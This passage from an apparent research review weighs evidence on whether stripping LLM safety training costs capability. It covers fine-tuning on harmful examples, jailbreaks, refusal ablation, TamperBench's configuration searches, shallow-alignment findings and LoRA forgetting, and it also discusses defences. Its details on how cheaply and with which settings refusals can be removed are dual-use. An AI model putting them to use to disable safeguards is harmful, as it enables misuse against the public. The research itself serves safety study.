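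Seven of the eight attacks work through the prompt. The eighth is fine-tuning, which the team applied to the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It was among the least damaging attacks, and Nikolić and colleagues report that it "largely" preserved accuracy in both subjects. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a later Anthropic study by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), summarises the loss from fine-tuning as near zero. The experiment that found the largest losses therefore gives little support to the idea that fine-tuning causes hidden losses, and if anything counts against it.

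This is only weak evidence, though, because the fine-tuning also gave the model practice in the tested subject. Nikolić and colleagues undid the refusal of maths by training the model on maths questions with correct answers, and they did the same for biology. That practice could have made up for any general damage the training did. People who remove real safety training use harmful or identity-shifting examples, which contain no such practice, and then want to use the model for other tasks.

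The refusals were also artificial, because they covered one subject and the team had only just added them. The only model they attacked with its developer's own safety training in place was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they did not fine-tune. A fairer test would be to teach a model to refuse maths, remove the refusal with examples that contain no maths, and then measure how well it solves maths problems.

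### Do losses from prompts carry over?

Those who think that removing safety training does little harm to a model's abilities can reply that the jailbreak results come from the prompts, because a contorted prompt lowers the quality of the answer. Once fine-tuning has changed the weights, they would say, the user can ask in plain words and avoid that loss.

Newer results from Anthropic fit that reply well, because they point to the prompt as the source of the difficulty. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Models tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text to the question (rank correlation 0.69). Many of the jailbreaks disguise the question, and in a check of three models, success at working out the question was closely correlated with success at answering it.

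The average loss was 33.1 percent for Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, and 7.7 percent for Opus 4.6, the strongest, when it reasoned at maximum effort. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2 percent under the strongest attack in the study. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks make a model less capable. That advice conflicts with what Nikolić and colleagues had found a year earlier, when Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights all lost a similar amount of capability.

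One finding partly supports the hidden-cost view. The loss was nearly twice as large on the test that needed the most reasoning (21.8 percent) as on the one that needed the least (12.0 percent). Zhu and colleagues call this pattern only suggestive, because they had just five tests, which also differ in subject and format. They suggest that small errors in reasoning compound from step to step, though they did not test this. If they are right, the same could happen in a model with slightly damaged weights, whatever the prompt.

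The reply therefore greatly weakens the jailbreak evidence, but it does not affect the toolkit's result. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their trivia questions in plain words, and the fine-tuned models still got lower ratings. To explain those ratings, a defender of the first view has to argue that the judge was rating style, which is possible, but nobody in these studies has shown it.

Stripped models may also change in ways that quality ratings and accuracy scores would miss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft paper, compares Gemma and Qwen models before and after refusal ablation, the method that had hardly affected the toolkit's ratings. The models repeatedly bet on a rise or a fall, a task that the originals completed 10,800 times without refusing. After ablation, the Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often and the Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both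 used fewer words of uncertainty when criticising their own reasoning, yet Gemma became less confident in its bets and Qwen more confident. Greater optimism would count as a loss of ability only if it made the bets worse, but users who relied on the stripped model's judgement would still be relying on a different judgement from the original's.

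## The view that the cost comes from how the training is done

The experiments described so far trained their models in different ways, which could explain why some found a loss of ability and others didn't. The third view is that models do become less able when fine-tuning removes their safety training, but because the fine-tuning is crude. It runs too long, changes the weights too much at each step, or uses badly chosen examples. On this view, more careful fine-tuning would remove the refusals and leave the rest of the model almost intact.

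If a model keeps its scores after fine-tuning removes its safety training, that single run shows that removal need not lower them. If the scores fall, the cause could be the loss of refusals or the way the training was done, and one run can't separate the two.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that much of the research rests on a few runs with arbitrary settings. They fine-tuned four small chat models on five harmless datasets, tried four versions of LoRA on each, and tested the models after each of five epochs. The models generally became less safe in the first two epochs and safer again later. By the last epoch, the two models with 8 billion weights gave harmful answers about as often as they had before fine-tuning. A team that stopped after one epoch could therefore have reported damage that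 a team training for five would not have found. These results concern safety, but a loss of ability measured at one arbitrary stopping point could be misleading for the same reason.

### Forty attempts at each model

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench partly to reduce the influence of arbitrary settings. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The set includes base models, chat models, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that earlier projects had hardened against tampering. Each model went through nine kinds of tampering:

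- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless text, to imitate a developer who weakens the refusals by accident
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful examples
- fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French
- three kinds of fine-tuning that add jailbreak wording to harmful examples
- an attack that leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt

For each combination of model and kind of fine-tuning, a search program tried 40 configurations, varying the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. It used earlier results to choose each new configuration and optimized only for a high StrongREJECT score. Hossain and colleagues then kept the most harmful version that met their 10 percent utility bound. They used a single published configuration for the attack on internal representations because that attack takes seven to eight times as much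 computing as a fine-tuning run.

All 21 models, including the five hardened ones, had at least one version within the utility bound that scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence, the best scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller searches on two larger models gave similar results.

Hossain and colleagues' results are much stronger evidence than the 2023 experiments that fine-tuning can remove safety training with little loss of ability. The 2023 teams each reported a few successes, while Hossain and colleagues succeeded at least once with every model they tried, holding every model to the same limit on lost ability.

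### The same search without the bound

Hossain and colleagues also looked at the most harmful version from each search, regardless of how much capability it had lost. For Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning on harmful examples, that version scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 59 percent for the original model. It had lost about 85 percent of the original's score above chance.

Yet Qwen3-8B, like the other undefended models of its size, also had a version within the bound that scored at least 0.86 on StrongREJECT. That version must have kept an MMLU-Pro score of about 53 percent or more. Because it lost its refusals and kept most of its ability, the loss of refusals can't by itself explain why another stripped version scored close to chance.

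Fine-tuning can also severely damage a model's abilities when nobody is trying to remove its refusals. While testing a defence, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the defence's harmless training data without applying the defence. The model's MMLU-Pro score dropped from about 0.45 to below 0.1, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that the training settings or data may need adjusting to prevent such catastrophic forgetting.

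Hossain and colleagues doubt that the collapsed Qwen3-8B is as dangerous as its StrongREJECT score suggests, because a model that has lost most of its ability to answer hard questions is unlikely to give anyone much practical help. The StrongREJECT judge doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a search for the highest score can select for confident nonsense. They describe the bound as a guard against "overfitting to the safety metric".

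Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a cruder mistake of this sort in Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Some of their models had trained on questions that take a one-letter or one-word answer, and they began to answer harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, which shows that automatic judges can become unreliable once a model's output stops looking like normal text. This doesn't show that the score for Qwen3-8B was wrong, because StrongREJECT gives marks for specificity and so should be less likely to misjudge a one-letter answer.

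Answers in the wrong format are unlikely to explain the 18 percent. Hossain and colleagues had a language model regrade the MMLU-Pro answers, and it agreed with the usual grading program 98.4 percent of the time. Regrading made a meaningful difference for only one model, a hardened one. But nobody tested whether the collapsed model could help with a dangerous task. Some misuse, such as producing a stream of abusive messages, takes little ability, and Hossain and colleagues concede that some attacks may not need to preserve the model's ability.

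### Losing refusals by another method

The other main evidence for the third view is the toolkit's finding that refusal ablation hardly lowers answer quality in either model family. In the nine models on which Dombrowski and colleagues used both methods, trivia ratings fell by 14 points on average after fine-tuning on harmful examples and by about 1 point after refusal ablation, even though the ablated version always complied with more of the dangerous biology questions.

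The comparison slightly favours refusal ablation, because the toolkit's version of it includes a check that the model's behaviour on harmless requests stays the same, and the toolkit describes no such check for fine-tuning. Part of the difference may therefore come from the check. People who hold the third view would readily accept this, since it would mean that fine-tuning could do better with a similar check.

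Independent results on MMLU also show little damage. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), refusal ablation changed the scores of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by at most 2.1 points, and four of the scores rose slightly. The test used 1,000 questions, so even the largest change is within sampling error.

Refusal ablation, which involves no fine-tuning, doesn't always preserve a model's other abilities this well. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, applied it to a model that their company had trained for military use. The share of soldiers' questions that the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its scores on other military tasks fell by only 2 percent on average. But its scores on general tests fell by 12.3 percent on average, and its score on GPQA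 Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions, fell by 27.8 percent.

### What the searches leave open

The military model's losses also pose a problem for the third view. FitzGerald and colleagues used an automatic search that favoured versions close to the original. The result scored well on the search's own measure of closeness, but that measure did not detect the losses. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, likewise found that limiting one measure of change did not limit the loss of capability.

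TamperBench has a milder form of this problem. Its main result shows only that a person can remove a model's safety training and keep its MMLU-Pro score. A model that passes the bound on that score may still have lost something else. Nearly all the models whose trivia ratings fell would have passed a similar bound on the toolkit's multiple-choice scores.

Noise also makes the bound looser than it looks. With 560 questions, a version that has actually lost 12 or 13 percent can score as if it had lost only 9. The selection somewhat favours such versions, because the more harmful versions tended to lose more ability. That tendency is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.39 between the change in StrongREJECT and the change in MMLU-Pro across 48 pairings of a model with a kind of tampering. This fits the third view, since a fixed loss of ability from removing refusals should produce a stronger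 correlation.

The view is also hard to refute as it stands, because whenever a stripped model turns out worse, defenders of the view can say that better training would have reduced the loss. A fair test would look for the smallest loss at a given compliance rate, across several kinds of ability. If that loss stayed above zero however many training configurations were tried, the remainder would come from losing refusals. The TamperBench search doesn't settle this, because it was designed to find the most harmful version, and ability was considered only afterwards.

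"Crude training" can mean bad settings or bad data, which need different remedies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an attempt to separate them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless questions with answers written by people, then repeated the training with the model's own answers. They ran the fine-tuning five times with different random seeds. Training on its own answers left the model much less harmful than training on the human ones, so most of the damage to its safety came from learning something new rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning. The experiment didn't measure ability, but if ability behaves the same way, careful settings will prevent only part of the loss.

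### The worst case and the typical case

TamperBench describes what a determined person can get by trying many times. Most people who fine-tune a model won't try 40 configurations, and the average loss of capability from their attempts is harder to establish.

The toolkit's results come closest. Across all 11 models that Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples, accuracy fell by an average of less than 1 point in each of the three subjects they tested. The average trivia rating fell from 90 to 77. The training was careful, since the toolkit can tune settings automatically and the team stopped runs early when further training no longer helped. A less careful user might do more damage, but some of the fall in the ratings may reflect how the judge scores style.

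Results from Hossain and colleagues suggest larger losses, with MMLU-Pro scores falling by 10 percent or more in 28 of the 48 pairings mentioned above. They don't say how they chose the version of each model, but these can't all be the versions selected under the bound, which excludes any loss above 10 percent. If they are the most harmful versions from each search, the figure shows the losses when someone pursues compliance and ignores everything else. Neither paper sampled ordinary users' attempts, so we have only a rough estimate of the typical loss, which is about a seventh of answer quality and little multiple-choice knowledge.

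A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should give most weight to the worst case, because a single skilled person can find a good training configuration and publish the resulting model for everyone else to download. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 removing the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, so a search of 40 attempts at that price would cost less than $8,000. A developer who tested only one clumsy run might see a badly damaged model and wrongly conclude that removing the refusals makes it harmless.

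The worst case doesn't show how much skill or luck an attacker needs. Two models could each have a version that scores 0.85 within the bound, even if almost any attempt succeeds on the first model and only 1 in 40 succeeds on the second. The typical score would distinguish them, and it is also the relevant number for developers who weaken a model's refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues partly address this by averaging the scores over the different kinds of malicious tampering, but each score in that average is already the best a search could find.

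### Where the three views part

The three views agree that fine-tuning can remove refusals and that some models keep their benchmark scores afterward. They disagree on the following questions, which further evidence can help settle.

- How does the amount of training data affect the loss? If refusals are a shallow habit, a few examples should remove them with little damage. On the third view, the risk lies in continuing to train after they have gone.
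- How much depends on the training method? If LoRA, full fine-tuning and different learning rates all gave the same loss, the third view would be in trouble.
- Does the content of the examples matter, given that harmless data lowered the trivia ratings too?
- What can standard benchmarks detect, and which abilities do they miss?
- Do larger models lose less? If so, results from models with 8 billion weights or fewer will overstate the cost for the models that cause most concern.
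- Do losses grow on long reasoning tasks, where a hidden cost should be largest?
- Can developers make removal costly on purpose? If they can, removal is cheap only because of how developers train refusals today.

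## Why a few hundred examples are enough, and what more examples do

Llama 2's safety training used about 100,000 examples, and 100 were enough to undo it. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Refusal may depend mainly on the first few words of a reply, or on a small share of the weights. Safety training may only reroute harmful requests inside the model, or further training may pull a model back towards what it learned in pretraining. All four could be true, and each affects how much ability we should expect a model to lose along with its refusals.

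### The opening words of a reply

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens already written. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, it began 96 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

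The team tested how much a reply's opening words matter by using base models, which have had no safety training. The base versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 69 and 85 percent of the requests. When the team made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue freely, the rates fell to 2 and 1 percent. Base models have learned from ordinary writing that text opening with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore make a model appear safe just by making such openings likely.

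Conversely, when the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42 percent of the time, rising to 56 percent with 20 tokens. The probabilities that the chat and base models gave to the tokens of a harmful answer differed most for the first few tokens and much less after that.

A change to the opening can have such a large effect because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If safety training cuts the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001, the answer becomes 5,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the later tokens don't change. But once something gets the model past the opening, little prevents it from completing the answer.

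### Where the training pushes hardest

Fine-tuning on harmful examples raises the probability of the tokens in the example answers. The training loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. If a chat model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, that token adds −ln 0.001 = 6.9 to the loss. Later tokens are easier to predict from the context, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, a tenth as much.

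Fine-tuning adjusts the weights using the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as a weight changes, rather than the loss itself. At the model's output, the gradient for making a word more likely is proportional to one minus the word's probability. This is 0.999 for the opening word and 0.5 for the later one, a difference of a factor of two. How that difference affects the gradient at the weights depends on the network. Qi and colleagues measured the gradients directly and found that they were much larger at the first few positions, where the losses were also larger.

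Later words contribute more to the total loss because there are more of them. In a 200-word answer, five opening words with a loss of 6.9 each add up to about 35, while the other 195 at 0.69 each add up to about 135. But the later words differ between examples, so their effects on the model should partly cancel, while every example pushes the model's opening words away from refusal.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The model's token probabilities shifted most at the start of its replies.

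If fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the opening of a response, then protecting the opening should preserve them. The team changed the training objective to discourage changes to the first five tokens strongly and changes to later tokens only weakly. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6 percent of requests, compared with 88.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9 and 81.6 percent. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) tested the same objective on five newer models with 300 harmful examples. Their rates of harmful answers were between 4 and 14 percent, compared with 96 to 97 percent without it. These results are the best evidence for the explanation, because the researchers intervened on the opening instead of only observing it. The weak constraint on later tokens may account for some of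 the effect.

Safety training can affect more than the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a different training schedule that made harmful text less likely throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of how strongly harmful text was suppressed averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 after standard training. Existing models may also detect harm well beyond the opening, even if they don't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through an answer, and examined the model's internal state at that point. The later the marker came, the more clearly the internal state separated harmful text from harmless text.

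### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that produce refusals in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2-Chat. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would affect the model's refusals of harmful requests and, separately, its answers to ordinary instructions. They then zeroed the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

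Removing less than 3 percent of the weights made the 7-billion-weight model almost entirely stop refusing. Its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent for the original. Guessing would score about 38 percent, because three of the tests offer two options and the others generally offer four. A fall from 58 to 50 percent would therefore remove about two-fifths of the model's score above chance.

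A second version of the experiment gave a cleaner result. Each weight matrix in this model can be broken down into 4,096 simple components, called ranks. Wei and colleagues removed components that mattered for refusals, after subtracting what those components shared with the ones that mattered for ordinary answers. In one case, the edited model complied with 71 percent of harmful requests asked in the normal way and still had 58 percent accuracy. The compliance figure comes from a search for refusal phrases, so it may be too high.

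These results depend on separating refusals from general ability first. When Wei and colleagues skipped that step and removed the weights with the highest scores for refusals, accuracy fell to about 35 percent. Removing only the most important of the 4,096 components lowered it to 38 percent. Both figures are close to what guessing would give. The researchers point out that a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so some of the weights behind refusals also support everything else the model does.

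Ordinary fine-tuning makes no such separation, and it may not change the weights that Wei and colleagues identified. They froze the weights most important for refusals, so that training could not alter them, and then fine-tuned the model on harmless examples. With 48 percent of all weights frozen, training on 100 examples still led the model to answer 94 percent of harmful requests, the same share as with none frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the refusal mechanism. If so, their removal experiments show that a model can lose its refusals while losing little else, but they can't be used to predict how much else it loses in fine-tuning.

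### A detour for harmful requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied what safety training changes inside a model. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with something to perform it on. Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, much as designing a cycle is harmless but designing a bomb is not. They then used three common safety training methods to train the models to respond to unsafe inputs with a single blank token.

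All three methods made only small changes to the weights, and these changes mainly affected unsafe inputs. They moved unsafe inputs into the null space of a weight matrix, which is the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. For example, a matrix that keeps the first number of a pair and multiplies the second by zero leaves (3, 0) unchanged but turns (0, 5) into (0, 0). Similarly, a layer of the model can let safe inputs through much as before while removing the content of unsafe ones.

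Jain and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, and found that safety training separated the two kinds there too. The changes they describe are in the MLP layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. This fits well with Wei and colleagues' finding that refusals and general ability overlapped less in those layers than in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

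If safety training barely changes how a model responds to harmless requests, reversing it should barely change those responses either. But fine-tuning that removes refusals may not exactly reverse the changes that safety training made. A refusal in the artificial language is also a single token, much simpler than the refusals of a real chat model.

### A pull back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the fragility of safety training by the amount of data behind it. The paper treats a language model as a compression program, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Its main theorem concerns a model fitted to three datasets: a large one representing pretraining, a small one representing safety training, and a much smaller one representing later fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to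 each of the other two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's own size.

If the pretraining text is 100,000 times as large as the safety data, a little fine-tuning would damage the model's fit to the safety data roughly 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same force pulls on both springs, but the stiffer one stretches less. In their experiments on models of several types and sizes, performance fell quickly until the models had reverted to their pretrained behaviour, then much more slowly.

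The theorem assumes that the model is fitted to all three datasets together. Real fine-tuning uses only the new examples, with nothing to preserve the model's fit to the pretraining text. The theorem therefore helps explain why refusals are more fragile than knowledge, but it does not rule out catastrophic forgetting.

If fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretraining, the model should also become worse at following instructions and answering clearly, even as it keeps its knowledge, because instruction tuning, like safety training, uses far less data than pretraining. The other explanations don't predict this loss. The results of Dombrowski and colleagues fit this prediction, since trivia ratings fell while multiple-choice scores hardly moved. However, a pull towards pretraining can't explain everything, because models stripped of their refusals still answer questions in full, which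 base models often fail to do. The examples used to remove refusals are themselves requests with answers, so they may preserve part of the instruction tuning.

### When the cost should be small, and when it might not be

Together, these explanations predict that a short run of fine-tuning will remove refusals and leave knowledge almost untouched. None of the four teams measured general ability after fine-tuning on harmful examples, so they did not test this prediction.

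In the 200-word example, the five opening words account for about a fifth of the total loss at the start, but less than 3 percent once training has raised their probability to 0.5. Nearly all further training then goes into the wording, style and content of the example answers, which have nothing to do with refusals. A run that continues well beyond this point may therefore change the model a great deal without making it any more compliant.

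The overlap that Wei and colleagues found is another reason for caution. Nothing in the training protects the shared weights unless the examples happen to use the same abilities, and a hundred short answers can't use everything a chat model can do.

### The amount of data as a dose

If a small number of examples removes refusals and ability declines only with more, someone could stop in between, and the model would lose almost no ability. The table compares studies that used different numbers of examples. A dash means the study reports no ability scores for those models.

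| Examples | Study | Harmful requests answered after training | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmless | Wei and colleagues | 53% | – |
| 50 harmless | Wei and colleagues | 91% | – |
| 50 harmless | Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | trivia rating 93 → 83 |
| 51 harmful | Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | trivia rating 93 → 70, biology accuracy unchanged |
| 100 harmless | Wei and colleagues | 94% | – |
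| 100 harmful | Qi and colleagues | 88% | – |
| 100 harmful | Yang and colleagues | 98–99.5% | average of six tests at most 1 point lower |
| 300 harmful | Goel and colleagues | 96–97% | – |
| 340 harmful | Zhan and colleagues, GPT-4 | 95% | MMLU −0.7 points, school maths −2 |
| 1,000 harmless | Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | trivia rating 93 → 81 |

The effect on refusals levels off early as examples are added. Wei and colleagues varied the number of examples on a single model, and most of the effect had appeared by 50 examples. Figures from different studies are only roughly comparable, because each study used its own requests and its own way of judging answers. Goel and colleagues, for instance, took their 300 training examples from the same collection of harmful requests they used for the test. On four other collections, harmful answers averaged between 31 and 85 percent.

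The number of examples also doesn't reliably predict how often a model gives harmful answers when the content of the examples differs. Goel and colleagues trained the same five models on 100 identity-shifting examples, and only 4 to 23 percent of the models' answers to harmful requests were harmful. Qi and colleagues had found about 80 percent after the same type of training on two older models.

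Evidence on how the smallest training sets affect ability comes from *Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025), which tested ten models before and after removing their refusals with ten examples. Most scores changed little, but grade-school maths scores fell in eight of the ten models, by about 4 to 5 points in three of them. Xie and colleagues consider the overall effect on usefulness insignificant and give no error bars, but a fall of 4 to 5 points on a test of about 1,300 problems is larger than sampling error.

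Compared with the earlier studies, these maths results show no sign that training on more examples leads to a larger loss of ability. Scores fell by an average of about 2 points with ten examples and about 1 point with the 100 that Yang and colleagues used, while GPT-4 lost 2 points after 340. The models and training methods differed too much to rule out an effect from the number of examples, but the results suggest that a model can lose ability even after training on very few.

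Dombrowski and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same models on 50 and on 1,000 harmless examples. On average, the larger set did not lower the trivia ratings any further, and four of the six Llama models rated higher with it. Larger sets may give a model more varied practice at answering, which could offset some of the damage.

Goel and colleagues come closest to testing several doses and measuring ability at each. They mixed harmful examples into ordinary instruction data in shares of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percent. At 1 percent, the five models already gave harmful answers to between 70 and 93 percent of requests, and larger shares did not consistently increase that rate. A judge model also preferred each model's ordinary answers to reference answers less often at 9 percent than at 1 percent. The drops ranged from 1 to 9 percentage points, but only the two largest, of 7 and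 9 points, clearly exceed sampling error on 1,000 prompts.

This series includes no scores for the untouched models or for models trained only on the ordinary data, so the loss of capability is unknown, including at the 1 percent share. None of these studies tested the same model's ability with different numbers of harmful examples, including zero, while keeping everything else the same.

### Examples and passes

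The amount of training depends on both the number of examples and how many times the training program goes through them. Qi and colleagues' six steps amount to about three passes over 100 examples, or about 300 readings of an example. Goel and colleagues used 20 passes over 300 examples, or 6,000 readings. With twenty times as much training, the rate of harmful answers was about 97 percent instead of 88 percent. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the 20 passes came after most of the refusals had gone.

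Repeating old examples also has a different effect from adding new ones. Once a model has almost memorised an answer, each word in it may have a probability of 0.99 and a loss of 0.01, which leaves little for training to correct. New examples produce new errors, and correcting them may overwrite something useful. With repetition, the risk is that a model that has memorised a handful of answers may reproduce their length and style everywhere.

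More passes over the training data don't always reduce refusals, since the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained generally became safer again in later passes. A study that reports only the number of examples therefore leaves out much of what determines how far refusals and ability decline.

### Which goes first

Fine-tuning on harmful examples probably removes refusals before it removes most general ability. Qi and colleagues eliminated most refusals in six steps, and Yang and colleagues found that models complied with nearly all harmful requests while their test scores changed little. But those scores come from the end of training, and the trivia ratings suggest that answer quality may already have declined by the time refusals disappear. To establish the order, researchers would have to test compliance and several abilities every few steps during the same run.

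Fine-tuning on harmless examples can reduce a model's abilities before it removes most of the model's refusals. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned their five models on the training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and then tested them on its test problems. Four of the five got worse, by 6 to 21 points, despite having practised this task. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 87 to 66 percent. The same four models still gave harmful answers to only 11 to 29 percent of harmful requests.

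Qi and colleagues had seen the opposite when they trained an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on the same kind of problems. Its score rose from 25.5 to 41.7 percent, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 1.5 to 3.3 percent. A weak model may have more to gain from worked solutions than a strong one, which can replace its own better methods with those in the examples. The number of examples at which ability starts to decline therefore depends on the model, since the same training data can improve one model and damage another.

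## LoRA, full fine-tuning, learning rate and forgetting

Training on the same hundred examples can change a model's weights a little or a lot, depending on the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights are trained. If the third view is right and only crude training damages a model's other abilities, these choices should largely determine how much ability a model keeps after its safety training is removed. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on ordinary fine-tuning that doesn't involve refusals.

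### What LoRA trains

A layer of a language model takes a list of numbers x, which represents a token, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Full fine-tuning changes W itself. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds a second term:

output = Wx + BAx

Training changes only the matrices A and B. Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A turns the 4,096 numbers in x into 16, and B turns those 16 back into 4,096. Together, A and B contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent as many as W. Most versions also multiply BAx by a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so adding A and B doesn't change the model's behavior until training begins.

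The rank limits what kind of change LoRA can make, but not how large the change is. At rank 16, the added term can respond to only 16 features of the input and push the output in only 16 directions. Training can still make the entries of A and B large, so a LoRA run at a high learning rate can change a model more than full fine-tuning at a low one.

### Why changing the weights causes forgetting

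Pretraining and instruction tuning leave a model with weights at which its loss on its old tasks is close to a minimum. At a minimum the slope is zero, so what matters for a small change is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises on either side. If δ is the list of changes to the weights and H is the matrix of curvatures, then

added loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

For a single weight, the increase in loss is half the curvature times the square of the change. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1. Moving the first by 0.1 adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.005. Moving the first by 0.2 adds 2.0, because doubling a change quadruples its effect. Two runs can therefore change the weights by the same total amount and cause very different amounts of forgetting.

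Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method for preventing forgetting, uses this formula directly. It adds a penalty to the new training loss for each weight, proportional to the square of the weight's change and to an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of refusals in fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting, so they apply the method with refusal as the old task. When the concern is lost capabilities, the old tasks are everything the model can do besides refuse.

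*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model trained with ordinary LoRA forgot a substantial part of its earlier ability, and that a penalty based on estimated curvature reduced this forgetting by about 4 percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced it further, but the model learned the new task more slowly or less well. The penalty also worked better when the researchers estimated the curvature from a broader set of data, as one would expect if different abilities depend on different weights.

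The formula assumes that the model is at a minimum for every old task, but a real model never is exactly, so a small change can also lower the loss on some old tasks. This is one possible reason why a few scores rise slightly after safety removal. The approximation fails for large changes, so it can't predict a collapse like that of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning.

### Learning rate and number of steps

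In the simplest form of training, each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. If every step points the same way, the total change is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, and the added loss is proportional to the square of that product. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel, so the total change grows with the square root of the number of steps and the added loss grows linearly with the number of steps.

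Doubling the learning rate therefore quadruples the forgetting in both cases if the number of steps stays the same. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the forgetting by two to four.

A higher learning rate may remove refusals in fewer steps. Suppose doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps needed, and training stops once the refusals are gone. If the steps all point the same way, the weights move as far as before and the model forgets the same amount. If the steps point in random directions, it forgets twice as much. A high learning rate does the most harm when training runs for a fixed number of steps, whether or not the refusals are already gone.

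In fine-tuning on harmful examples, the early steps probably largely add up, because they all push the model's opening words away from refusal. Later steps probably cancel in part but still move the weights. Most modern training programs also rescale the gradient, which keeps the steps fairly large even when the errors have become small. A long run can therefore keep changing the model well after it has learned the behavior in the examples.

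LoRA restricts the direction of the weight change, which reduces forgetting if the directions it uses have low curvature and increases it otherwise. Experiments are needed to determine whether LoRA or full fine-tuning causes more forgetting.

### How much less LoRA forgets

The best-known comparison is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. Others used question-and-answer pairs, about 110,000 for programming and 395,000 for mathematics, for 1 to 16 passes. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for a good learning rate for each method. LoRA's best learning rates were about ten times as high as those for full fine-tuning, so comparing them at equal rates would have been misleading.

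To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and a set of school science questions. All three are multiple-choice tests, and random guessing would average about 33 percent. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, after training on the programming questions.

| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 60.9 |
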